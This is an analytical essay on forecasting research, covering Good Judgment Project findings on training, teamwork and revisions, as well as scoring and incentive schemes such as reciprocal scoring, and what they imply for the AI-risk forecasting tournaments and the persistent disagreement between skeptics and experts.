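*Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes an experiment that randomly assigned two kinds of engagement, training and teamwork. The training took about 45 minutes and taught people to look up how often similar events had happened, average several estimates, and watch for overconfidence and confirmation bias. Some forecasters worked alone, while others joined online teams of up to 25 people (15 in the second year), where they shared articles and criticised one another's reasons. In the first year, a third group worked alone but could see the distribution of other people's forecasts.

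This table gives average Brier scores in the second year, for questions that stayed open at least a month.

| | Forecasts from the first week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, no training | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Alone, training | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Team, no training | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| Team, training | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Superforecaster teams | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

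Working in teams improved accuracy more than training did. Training still improved it by 8–10% in each of the four seasons, which is a lot for less than an hour's work. Forecasters who could see other people's forecasts but not discuss them did better than people working alone and worse than teams, so discussion helped beyond just seeing the forecasts. It may have helped by spreading facts as much as arguments, since team members shared news stories.

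Nobody assigned the superforecasters at random, so we can't separate the effect of their elite teams from the skill that got them in.

Waiting helped more than either intervention. Untrained people working alone improved by 0.20 between the first week and the last, while putting them in a team improved their first-week score by 0.08. People who forecast in the last week may have been more diligent than average, which would exaggerate the gain from waiting, but the main reason for the gain is surely that questions get easier to answer as their deadlines approach. Someone who spread their probability evenly over the possible answers would have scored about 0.53 across the first two years' questions. People working alone did not do much better than that in the first week, on questions that typically closed within a few months.

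### Time and revisions

Forecasters chose how long to think and how often to come back. Mellers, Stone and colleagues (*The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, 2015) analysed 743 people who took part in both of the first two years and made at least 30 forecasts.

| | Who decided | Correlation with error |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Researchers, at random | −0.17 |
| Working in a team | Researchers, at random | −0.30 |
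| Time spent before forecasting | Forecaster | −0.30 |
| Number of forecasts per question | Forecaster | −0.49 |
| Number of questions attempted | Forecaster | 0.07 (not significant) |

A negative correlation means that people with more of the factor made smaller errors. The number of forecasts per question was the best single predictor and accounted for about a quarter of the variation in accuracy. A defender of the engagement explanations could cite this as proof that effort improves accuracy.

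But this number is also the weakest evidence about cause. Intelligent and well-informed people revised more often, and they would probably have done well anyway. People may also revise more because they enjoy being good at forecasting. When Mellers and colleagues (2015) scored only each person's first forecast on a question, the advantage of frequent revisers disappeared. They got ahead later, when they returned to the question and took account of what had happened since.

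The figure for time is also hard to apply to the AI exchanges. The paper gives the average time before a forecast as 3.6 minutes, but its table labels the same number as seconds and the researchers had converted the times to logarithms, so I would not rely on the exact value. Any plausible reading is far below the 80 hours that the median skeptic worked in 2023. The finding suggests that taking care over a forecast for a few minutes makes it better.

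### Why good forecasters take small steps

Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2020), in *Small steps to accuracy*, studied how forecasters revised their estimates across all four years. The 515 forecasters worked alone on 481 questions, half of which closed within 81 days. The average forecaster made two forecasts per question, the original and one revision, and moved by 20 percentage points when revising. Superforecasters made about five forecasts per question and moved by 11 points per revision.

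Both habits predicted accuracy on questions the researchers had set aside for testing. An average untrained forecaster would score 0.36, compared with 0.33 for someone who made 2.8 forecasts per question and 0.39 for someone who made 1.1. The difference between people who changed their estimates by about 10 points at a time and those who changed them by about 31 was just as large. Re-entering the same number, which made up 19% of forecasts, was associated with slightly worse accuracy.

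Forecasters who updated in small steps had usually started closer to the truth and so had less far to move, which means their accuracy can't simply be credited to the small steps. Atanasov and colleagues checked this by recalculating everyone's last forecasts as if they had moved less or more each time. Shrinking the steps made scores up to 4% worse. Enlarging them by 20–30% made scores 0.3% better on average, so forecasters were underreacting to news, but only slightly. In a second test, based on how much forecasts bounced around, everyone except the people who took small steps overreacted. Randomly assigned training reduced the size of people's steps by 12%, although the module didn't include advice to take smaller steps.

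Many small updates can add up to a large change in a forecast. Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 5% chance, and each week brings a news story with a Bayes factor of 1.3 in favor of it. The first story raises the estimate to 6.4%. After ten stories the estimate is 42%, and after twenty it is 91%, though no single story moves it by more than about 6.5 percentage points. If twelve of the stories had pointed toward the event and eight away from it, the estimate would have ended at 13%.

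Without news stories, a forecaster who revises well should hardly move, however many hours they spend on the question. The 2023 project was close to this situation. The concerned group's median odds moved about as far as one such story would move them, and the skeptics' moved less. Moving a skeptic from 0.1% to 25% would take about 22 such stories, all pointing the same way. An argument can change a forecast as a news story does if the forecaster has never heard it, but most of the skeptics had been through the arguments the year before.

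The movement that did occur fits the tournament pattern fairly well, because half of the concerned participants who lowered their estimates credited the news.

The participants may have underreacted, as forecasters in the Good Judgment Project did, but correcting for an error of that size would change little. If every update had been 30% larger, the skeptics would have ended at 0.126% instead of 0.12%, and the concerned group at 18.5% instead of 20%. People may underreact far more on a question about 2100, where they will never get a score to learn from. The project couldn't test this, because all its questions resolved.

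The passage of time also moves forecasts on short questions, but it has almost no effect on long ones. In September 2011, the tournament included a question on whether a clash involving government forces in the South or East China Sea would kill a civilian by the end of the year. The best forecasters began at roughly 20% and came down gradually as nothing happened. They were right to do so, because if a clash is equally likely at any time, a 20% chance over four months falls to about 11% after two months without one. Eight weeks of the 2023 project were about 0.2% of the time left until 2100, which would lower a 25% estimate by less than a twentieth of a percentage point.

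On 11 December, a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death, and the question resolved as "yes". The trained teams scored 1.44, worse than untrained people working alone, who scored 1.31, although the trained teams were better forecasters over the tournament as a whole. One resolved question can easily give the worse forecaster the better score, and the question about AI and 2100 will resolve only once.

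The superforecasters among the skeptics earned that title in this tournament or in later ones like it. In its second year, superforecasters made an average of 7.8 forecasts per question, compared with 1.6 for regular teams. They seem willing to change their minds when something happens, but they may not have seen enough happen to change their estimates of AI risk.

### Longer horizons

It is less clear how far ahead this skill extends. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* quotes a finding that superforecasters looking 300 days ahead were more accurate than regular forecasters looking 100 days ahead. Rosenberg and colleagues cite an average of 214 days for a comparison by Good Judgment Inc., the project's commercial successor. A blog post by Alpha Theory, whose clients forecast stocks, may describe the same comparison. It reports that superforecasters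 had 36% less error than general forecasters over 108 questions. I would treat the size of that advantage cautiously, since Good Judgment Inc. sells superforecasters' services, and it covers less than a year in any case.

Evidence on forecasts made ten or more years ahead is scarce because it is slow to collect. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* points out that the ideal study would test different methods on many long-range questions, but that researchers would have to wait at least ten years for each result. So researchers mostly study old forecasts that happened to be recorded.

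Tetlock asked experts in 1988 and again in 1997 for the chance that countries' borders or nuclear status would change over the following 5, 10 and 25 years. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) scored these forecasts in *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics*. They chose these subjects to give the forecasters a reasonable chance of success, because borders and nuclear arsenals rarely change. They argue that predictability tends to decline over time, but at different rates for different subjects. Specialists beat generalists on nuclear proliferation, though not on borders. In *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, a reply to commentators, the researchers call it surprising that the specialists could tell cases of proliferation from cases of non-proliferation as far as 25 years ahead.

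This modestly supports the AI experts, because people who knew a subject well did better than well-informed generalists. The concerned group could fairly ask why nuclear weapons should be the only such subject. But telling cases apart is a different skill from getting the level right. A specialist who gives a 40% chance of acquiring the bomb to the countries that later do, and 20% to those that don't, separates the two groups perfectly but still badly overestimates the danger if only one country in twenty ends up with a bomb. The dispute over AI is about the level of a single probability, with no comparable cases to rank it against. Specialists on proliferation also had several past cases to learn from.

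In 2022, Karger and colleagues thought it likely that the useful people in a tournament on existential risk would be short-range updaters whose judgments guide small policy adjustments. They also thought the tournament would be worth running even if it improved forecasts only one to five years out. That is a reasonable defence of such tournaments, but it means no longer expecting scores to settle who is right about 2100.

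Tournaments in 2025 and 2026 have added little evidence about how effort affects long-range forecasts. Members of the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel spend well under an hour on each survey, so their long-range answers are quick judgments from informed people. *The promises and pitfalls of long term forecasting*, a post about the early results of another long-range tournament, says the forecasts "read more like opinion polls" than predictions. Nobody can yet check whether more work would have produced better answers in either case, because the questions are still open. Organisers could already measure whether more work changes the answers, but they would need to assign the extra hours at random, as the Good Judgment Project did with its training, and none of these exercises seems to have done so.

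### Better forecasts and closer forecasts

*Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) presented such competitions as a tool for improving the quality of debate. A debate might be better because it makes people more accurate or because it brings them to agree, and one can happen without the other. Suppose two people give an event a 30% and a 70% chance, and the event later happens. If a discussion moves them to 50% and 90%, both have become more accurate, but they are still 40 points apart. If it moves them both to 30%, they agree, but their average error has grown.

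The published results of the Good Judgment Project are about accuracy. Mellers and colleagues (2014) don't report whether forecasts within a team converged, and the team website didn't systematically show members each other's forecasts. The researchers have a dated record of every forecast, so they should be able to check for convergence.

The accuracy figures limit how far apart the teams' forecasts can have been. On a yes/no question, the average Brier score of a group's members equals the score of their average forecast plus twice the variance of their forecasts, so the variance can't exceed half the average score. Teams in the second year averaged 0.16 on last-week forecasts, which limits the standard deviation to about 28 points. Untrained people working alone averaged 0.26, which limits it to about 36 points. Teams may have agreed more than people working alone, but we can't conclude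 this from the scores because both groups could have been well under these limits.

The cap exists only because the questions resolved. By the last week, the news had usually mostly settled a question, and anyone who followed it ended up near the same number as everyone else, whether or not a teammate had persuaded them. Two people who disagree about 2100 can both follow the news closely for years without their estimates converging.

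The researchers also assigned people to teams at random, so the teams weren't made up of opponents. Atanasov and colleagues note that a question about the leadership of Zimbabwe probably stirred little passion in forecasters who were mostly American. No one had defended a position on Zimbabwe in public or had colleagues who would be disappointed if they changed their minds. An experiment closer to FRI's would recruit people from two sides of an ongoing dispute, put some in mixed teams, have others forecast alone, and ask about events due within the year.

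## Paying for forecasts that cannot be checked

The Good Judgment Project's forecasters could expect to be scored because their questions closed within months. An organiser who wants to reward accuracy about 2100 has to promise money in 2100 or pay for something other than accuracy. If neither option gives forecasters much reason to be careful, participants in the AI exchanges had little at stake. Other experiments help answer whether larger stakes would have changed their estimates.

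### What a prize in 2100 is worth

At 5% annual interest, $2.70 invested in 2026 grows to $100 by 2100, so a promise of $100 in 2100 is worth about $2.70 today, even to someone who is sure that they or their heirs will collect it.

A scoring rule makes the incentive weaker still, because a forecaster's honesty affects only a small part of the prize. Suppose an organiser turns the Brier score into a payment of

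$1,000 × (1 − (q − x)²),

where q is the reported probability and x is 1 if the catastrophe happens and 0 if it doesn't. Someone who believes p but reports q expects to lose $1,000 × (p − q)² compared with reporting p. For a person who believes 5% and reports 0.1%, the loss is $1,000 × 0.049², or $2.40 in 2100. That is about 6 cents today. A member of the 2023 concerned group who believed 25% and reported 0.1% would lose $62 in 2100, or $1.68 today.

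This assumes that the organiser pays out whatever happens, but nobody can collect after an extinction. The expected payment is then (1 − p) × $1,000 × (1 − q²), which is highest when q is zero, whatever the forecaster believes. Someone who believes the risk is 5% would now expect to *gain* $2.37 in 2100 by reporting 0.1% instead. So the readers who complained to Alexander that nobody gets a trophy after the apocalypse were right that the incentive favours low forecasts. But the gain is again worth only about 6 cents today, so it is hard to believe that it explains the superforecasters' low estimates.

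A logarithmic score punishes confident mistakes more severely, but it has the same problem. A forecaster who reports 0.1% instead of 5% scores 0.02 points higher (in base-10 logarithms) if humanity survives and 1.70 points lower if it goes extinct, when no one would be left to bear the penalty.

Two people who disagree could avoid this with a bet in which the skeptic pays first. The skeptic gives the worried person $100 today, to spend before any catastrophe, and the worried person's estate repays a larger sum in 2100 if humanity survives. At 5% interest, a skeptic who puts the risk at 0.1% should accept any repayment above about $3,700, and someone who puts it at 25% should agree to repay up to about $4,900, so any amount in between should suit both. But few people would trust a stranger's heirs to honour a bet, and the interest rate affects the terms far more than the disagreement does.

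### How reciprocal scoring works

Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, proposed paying forecasters for predicting other forecasters instead. An organiser who uses the method goes through four steps:

1. Recruit people with strong forecasting records and divide them into two teams that can't communicate.
2. Let each team research and discuss the question, then collect a forecast from every member.
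3. Find the median forecast of each team.
4. Pay each person according to how close their forecast came to the *other* team's median.

Suppose the five members of one team put the chance of some disaster by 2100 at 1%, 2%, 4%, 6% and 15%, for a median of 4%. If each member of the other team gets a bonus of $100 minus $1 for each squared percentage point between their forecast and that median, a forecast of 5% earns $99 and one of 10% earns $64. The organiser can pay them the same week. Someone who expects the other team's median to be 5% but reports 0.1% expects to lose about $24, compared with 6 cents under the $1,000 prize for 2100.

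The method is supposed to elicit honest forecasts because a forecaster can't see what the other team is doing. The best way to predict what careful people will conclude from the evidence is usually to study the evidence carefully yourself. Karger and colleagues put this in a simple model, in which a forecaster chooses a forecast f and an amount of effort e to maximise

−α(f − θ)² − π(f − m)² − C(e).

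Here θ is the true answer, m is the average of everyone's forecasts, α is how much the forecaster cares about the truth, π is the size of the prize and C(e) is the burden of effort e. Each forecaster gets an unbiased hint about θ, which is less noisy if they put in more effort. Their best forecast is a weighted average of their best guesses of θ and m. Since the other forecasters' hints are also unbiased, both guesses equal the forecaster's own hint, so each forecaster reports their own hint. A larger prize makes effort more worthwhile, even though nobody observes θ.

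The game can also turn out badly. In Karger and colleagues' example, Anna, Bob and Charlie estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century and win a prize if their answers match. They could all say zero without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. Each of these is an equilibrium, meaning that nobody can do better by changing only their own answer. If Bob and Charlie know that at least one person always does the serious work, and everyone who does the work expects others who do it to reach the same answer, only the third equilibrium remains.

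That second assumption isn't justified for AI risk. Participants in the 2022 tournament had months to do the work, and the two groups' medians still differed by a factor of about 8 in odds. The proof applies to people who would agree if they tried hard enough, but we don't know whether AI risk forecasters would.

### Tests on questions with answers

Karger and colleagues tested the method in June 2021 on people recruited through Prolific, a site for online studies. Participants forecast ten quantities for 30 June, such as COVID-19 cases, temperatures and oil prices. The researchers randomly assigned the 1,284 who passed their checks to one of three conditions. In the Brier condition, the five people whose forecasts came closest to the actual outcomes won $100 each. In the reciprocal condition, the $100 prizes went to the five whose forecasts came closest to those of a panel of 17 superforecasters,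 who answered the same questions for Brier-scored prizes. In the control condition, the researchers said they wouldn't score anyone and would give five people $100 at random.

| Median for each condition | Control | Brier | Reciprocal | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error of central forecast | −0.34 | −0.53 | −0.52 | −0.87 |
| Error of whole range of forecasts | −0.32 | −0.61 | −0.51 | −0.82 |
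| Minutes spent | 37 | 41 | 44 | 135 |
| Sources used per question | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.35 | 2.0 |

Errors are measured in standard deviations relative to the control group's average, and lower numbers are better. The reciprocal group did as well as the Brier group on the central forecasts and slightly worse on the whole range (p = 0.03). Both groups beat the control group on both measures.

The stakes in this experiment were tiny. Five $100 prizes among more than 400 people come to about $1.20 per person, and the control group had the same amount of money available. Tying the prizes to accuracy was enough to get a few more minutes of work and better forecasts. However, the control group also knew that nobody would score them, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the money from the effect of expecting to be scored.

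It also tested reciprocal scoring under favourable conditions. The superforecasters were good at forecasting oil prices three weeks ahead, so someone trying to match their answers was also aiming for an accurate forecast. With AI risk, the two sides disagree about whether the superforecasters' answers are a good target.

In their second study, Karger and colleagues applied the method to questions that nobody could resolve. In August 2020, two teams of a dozen proven forecasters spent two weeks estimating how many Americans would die of COVID-19 in 2020, and how many would die if the government immediately adopted each of 13 policies or bundles of policies. The teams did not communicate with each other, but their rankings of the policies by estimated lives saved had a correlation of 0.83.

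Karger and colleagues rightly treat this as a sign that the method gives stable answers. But stable answers can be wrong, as the forecasts of total deaths show. The forecasters agreed fairly closely on those too, with a combined median of 280,000 deaths in 2020 and 110,000 in 2021. The United States reported just under 379,000 in 2020 and had already reported almost 317,000 for 2021 by late September.

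The policy rankings can't be scored the same way, but later research supports some of them. A study of 114 European regions found that restrictions on large gatherings did little, and the forecasters had ranked a ban on gatherings of more than 50 people second from last. But they ranked a strict three-week stay-at-home order as the best single policy, and several later studies found only weak evidence for such orders. Karger and colleagues suggest that the orders in those studies were often looser than the one in their question.

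### The reward for knowing what others think

Reciprocal scoring pays forecasters for accurately predicting other forecasters' answers. This makes no difference when a forecaster expects the others to share their view, but otherwise it rewards giving the answer they expect from the others over the one they believe.

Suppose that during the 2022 tournament an argument had persuaded a superforecaster that the chance of extinction from AI was 3%, but they expected the median superforecaster to stay at 0.38%. If the organisers had paid them for matching other superforecasters, the report that paid best would have been 0.38%, which would have hidden their change of mind. If the organisers had paid them for matching the AI experts, it would have been 3%. In both cases, the choice of panel would have determined which answer paid best.

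In an anonymous survey after the COVID-19 tournament, Karger and colleagues asked participants whether they had tried to game the system. Of the 19 who finished the survey, 12 said they had always reported their exact beliefs. The other 7 said they sometimes had not, and put the average difference between their beliefs and their reports at only 15%. But these forecasters had similar records and little reason to think that the other team was biased on this subject. Someone who thinks AI safety researchers live in a bubble, or that superforecasters haven't understood the arguments, has much more reason to misreport their beliefs.

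Private information raises a similar difficulty. A forecaster who has read an obscure article has an incentive to ignore it if the other team won't have seen it. Karger and colleagues propose using large teams. If each of 50 people on the other team has a 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that they all miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. But if each person's chance is only 1%, the other team misses the article 61% of the time. The most useful evidence about AI may be equally unlikely to reach the other team, for instance when a researcher has seen an unreleased model or has a well-founded impression that is hard to put into words, as McCluskey thought he had in 2022.

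FRI also found that the participants who were best at predicting other people's forecasts gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction from every source. These skeptics might have scored well without any special insight into other people or AI. Superforecasters made up more than half of the tournament, and their estimates were low. People tend to assume that others think as they do, so those who happen to be near the median will predict it well. The finding is therefore not clear evidence that the risks are low, although there is some evidence that people who are good at predicting others are also more accurate about the near future.

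Srinivasan, Karger and Chen proved in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (2023) that a market can reward honest predictions even if nobody observes the outcome. Traders make predictions one after another, and after each prediction the market closes with some fixed probability. The organiser pays everyone except the last few traders according to how close they came to the final prediction, which is used in place of the outcome because the final trader has seen all the earlier predictions. This only works if earlier traders expect the final one to interpret the evidence roughly as they do, so a concerned trader who expects a skeptic to trade last has the same problem as the superforecaster above. The proof also assumes rational traders, so it doesn't show what people who disagree about AI would do in such a market.

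### Prizes for the best forecaster

Even when questions resolve, organisers can undermine a good scoring rule by the way they award money. Witkowski and colleagues (2021), in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, point out that proper scoring rules encourage honesty if everyone is paid based on their score, but not if only the best forecaster wins. Forecasters can often improve their chance of coming first by reporting more extreme probabilities than they believe.

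Suppose 100 entrants forecast the same ten independent events, and all of them believe each event has a 70% chance of happening. If everyone reports 70%, they tie and each has a 1% chance of the prize. If one entrant instead reports 100% for every event, that entrant wins outright if at least nine happen, which has a probability of about 15%. Their expected Brier score gets worse, from 0.21 to 0.30, but their chance of winning is about 15 times as high.

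Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, found similar problems on real sites. They argue that Metaculus tournaments gave forecasters a reason to distort their probabilities to finish in the top few places, and to withhold information from rivals. The scoring rule on Good Judgment Open, a public site run by the Good Judgment Project's successor, was not proper.

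Karger and colleagues' first study gave prizes to the top five, so in principle it had this flaw. Concentrating prizes too heavily would also be a bad way to reward forecasts of AI risk. The two sides differ most on long-run forecasts, and a contestant who wanted to stand out would have a reason to move further from everyone else.

### What the 2022 tournament paid for

FRI knew about most of these difficulties when it designed the tournament. While recruiting, the organisers asked for at least three hours a week for 12 to 16 weeks and said they would pay between $2,000 and $10,000, depending on engagement and accuracy. Someone who put in the minimum time would earn between about $40 and $280 an hour. The total payment was far more than the Good Judgment Project's $150 or $250 for a season, so participants had a fair amount of money at stake, but hardly any of it depended on whether their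 own estimates for 2100 were right.

| What FRI rewarded | When it could judge the result |
|---|---|
| Reasons that persuaded other participants | 2022 |
| Predictions of other participants' forecasts | 2022 |
| Accuracy on short-run questions | 2024 and 2030 |
| Accuracy of a person's own estimates for 2100 | Not rewarded |

Money due in 2024 or 2030 still had value to someone forecasting in 2022. At 5% interest, a dollar due in 2030 was worth about 68 cents, and a dollar due in 2100 about 2 cents. The money held back for 2030 was therefore a reasonable incentive, if participants trusted FRI to pay.

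The second row is the tournament's version of what the 2022 report by Karger and colleagues calls shadowing. The report suggests that organisers pair each question that won't resolve for years with a request to predict the other team's answer. Participants can then learn from their results within days. The report treats these scores as a "silver standard" and advises researchers to trust them only if they reduce noise or bias or help to predict real outcomes. Asking both questions also avoids the worst problem with reciprocal scoring, because people can state their own belief in one answer and predict the other team's in the second.

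But none of these rewards gave participants a reason to change their own estimates for 2100. The persuasion prize went to people who changed others' minds, and those they persuaded got nothing for it. The prize for predicting others rewarded a skeptic for knowing that the experts would say 3%, even if the skeptic didn't take them seriously. A participant who cared only about money would have written convincing arguments, studied the other side's numbers, worked hard on the short-run questions and kept their original estimate for 2100.

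So the stakes explanation describes the tournament accurately. It is not yet clear whether rewards for accuracy made any difference where FRI did offer them.

### Questions that pay and questions that don't

The same people answered short-run and long-run questions in the same tournament, so comparing their answers to the two is the best available test. If low stakes explain why estimates barely move, the two sides should have converged more on the short-run questions, which FRI would score. Karger told Rodriguez that they converged very little on those questions, but that they often had little to disagree about there.

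The published comparisons mostly support him. The tournament participants most and least worried about AI agreed surprisingly closely on 45 shorter-run indicators. According to FRI's report, as quoted on Astral Codex Ten, there was "little or no separation" between the groups on three questions about how well AI would do on standard tests by 2030.

However, groups whose typical forecasts are similar can still disagree about how likely surprises are. The experts' odds for the results that AI actually achieved on those three tests were 2.7 to 4.3 times as high as the superforecasters' odds. The gap was wider on some other questions.

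| Question | Superforecasters | Experts | Ratio of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olympiad gold for an AI by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 4.0 |
| Bostrom affirms by 2030 that AGI exists | 1% | 9% | 9.8 |
| Human extinction from AI by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% | 8.1 |

The gap on the Bostrom question, which resolves by 2030, was at least as large as the gap on extinction by 2100, though the rows may not cover exactly the same experts. If the lack of a payment caused the disagreement over extinction, we would expect a smaller gap on a question with a deadline only eight years away.

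A defender of the stakes explanation has two decent replies. First, the quadratic rule barely penalizes errors about rare events, whenever they resolve. Someone who believed 9% and reported 1% would expect to lose only $6.40 of a $1,000 prize. Believing 77% and reporting 25%, which is also about a tenfold difference in odds, would cost about $270. Even a question that resolves soon may therefore offer almost no reward for taking the other side's low or high estimate seriously. Karger and colleagues anticipated this in their 2022 report, which lists choosing a scoring rule that works for very small probabilities among its ten challenges.

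Second, the prospect of a score could affect people's forecasts before they meet anyone who disagrees. The incentive would then explain the agreement on short-run questions, and discussion would have no disagreement left to narrow. But people with different views of AI may also agree because they expect much the same next few years, and these data can't distinguish between the two explanations.

Forecasts about other subjects offer a little evidence. As Alexander noticed, the groups basically agreed about the extent of global warming, a slow process with good models and a long record. They disagreed by a factor of more than seven about extinction from nuclear war. Nobody was going to win much money for being right about either in the distant future. A lack of reward apparently doesn't make people disagree when they have a good record to extrapolate from, though it may leave them free to disagree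 when they don't.

The comparison is modest evidence against the stakes explanation. A better version would use only questions where the groups started far apart, and measure the gap on each at the end of the first stage, when participants had forecast alone, and again in October 2022. It would then check whether the gap shrank more on the questions that FRI would score. The table can't show this because it gives only the final gaps, and a ratio of 9.8 might have started at 20.

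### Do larger stakes change what people believe?

Paying people more for their forecasts might make them work harder, report their beliefs more honestly, or change their beliefs. Only a change in belief would close a sincere disagreement.

The evidence that money increases effort is good. In Karger and colleagues' first study, the two groups competing for accuracy prizes spent 4 to 7 minutes longer on the survey than the control group. Enke and colleagues tested much larger sums in *Cognitive Biases: Mistakes or Missing Stakes?* (2023). They gave 1,236 college students in Nairobi problems that people often get wrong, such as estimating a probability without neglecting the base rate, or estimating a quantity without staying too close to an arbitrary number they had just seen. Some students received no bonus for good answers, some could win a normal laboratory payment, and others could win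 a hundred times as much, which was more than a month's income.

The very high stakes made students take 40% longer to answer. Their performance improved only slightly or not at all, and the money did not come close to removing the bias in any task. If someone neglects base rates because they don't know they should use them, spending longer on the same approach doesn't help. The short forecasting training in the Good Judgment Project improved accuracy more than a month's income did here, although the tasks were different.

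This suggests that a large prize would probably have made participants in the AI exchanges work harder without bringing their estimates much closer together. Money barely helped the students, even though their problems had correct answers that the experimenters could check. With AI risk, nobody can say which side is mistaken. Many participants suspected the other side of bias, so paying both sides to think harder might only have led them to defend their original estimates at greater length.

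Money seems to make people's answers more honest. Republicans and Democrats often give different answers to factual questions, such as whether the deficit rose under Bill Clinton. In *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics* (2015), Bullock, Gerber and colleagues offered some people small payments for correct answers, or for admitting that they didn't know. The gap between the parties shrank sharply. Participants could hardly have learned much about the deficit while answering a survey, so many of them must have known, or at least suspected, that their usual answer was wrong and given it to support their party.

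Estimates of AI risk may partly be cheering for a side. A researcher who says 25% may be telling colleagues that the problem matters, and a skeptic who says one in a million may be expressing impatience with the subject. If so, a small payment for accuracy should quickly narrow the gap between them, without any arguments. The tournament offers some evidence that cheering isn't the main problem. FRI paid participants to predict other people's forecasts accurately, which gave anyone who was only cheering a reason to stop on those questions. Yet Karger and colleagues found that strong AI-risk proponents overestimated others' long-range forecasts of AI risk. They seem to have sincerely believed that more people agreed with them, and the payment didn't correct that belief.

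There is less evidence that money changes beliefs directly. In Karger and colleagues' first study, people who could win a prize became more accurate, so some of them presumably looked things up and changed their minds. But they were forecasting oil prices and temperatures, which they could research in minutes and had no stake in. FRI's participants had already looked things up, and rewarding them for further research would do little if there was nothing more to find.

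### Other reasons to be accurate

Most people who defend the AI exchanges against the stakes explanation say that participants had plenty of other reasons to try. Superforecasters value their reputations, AI safety researchers care about whether humanity survives, and some people in the 2023 project kept working after their paid hours ran out. In their 2022 report, Karger and colleagues expected participants to be motivated partly by a wish to reduce the risks for its own sake. They also considered whether payment might weaken this motivation, since some psychologists think that people paid for a task start to see the money as their reason for doing it. They took the more optimistic view that rewards that feel like recognition for an achievement strengthen people's own motivation.

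One participant, commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement, said the tournament felt like a drag at times. They kept going because they had made a commitment, wanted the world to have more forecasting, and could earn money both for doing well and for staying. Another engaged less than they had wanted to because the work took so much effort and their intrinsic motivation kept fading. About half of the experts dropped out, so the second experience was probably not unusual.

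The reply is only partly convincing for the 2022 tournament, because curiosity and good intentions got people to sign up but did not keep all of them working on 59 questions for months. It is much more convincing for 2023, when the skeptics typically worked up to the paid limit on a single topic, and those who did would not have needed a bonus to make them think about AI.

Even in 2023, these motives encouraged effort more than accuracy. Someone who cares about preventing a catastrophe has reason to find out how likely it is, but also to prefer raising a false alarm to missing a real threat. An AI safety researcher's reputation depends partly on colleagues who share their worry. A superforecaster's depends on scores, and this question will never be scored. Neither would lose much standing among the people they see most by leaving their estimate unchanged.

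A large enough prize might correct for that, but a prize for matching a panel would lead forecasters to seek one group's approval instead of another's. No prize for forecasts about 2100 can restore the prospect of embarrassing feedback, because nobody in the tournament will find out in time whether they were wrong.
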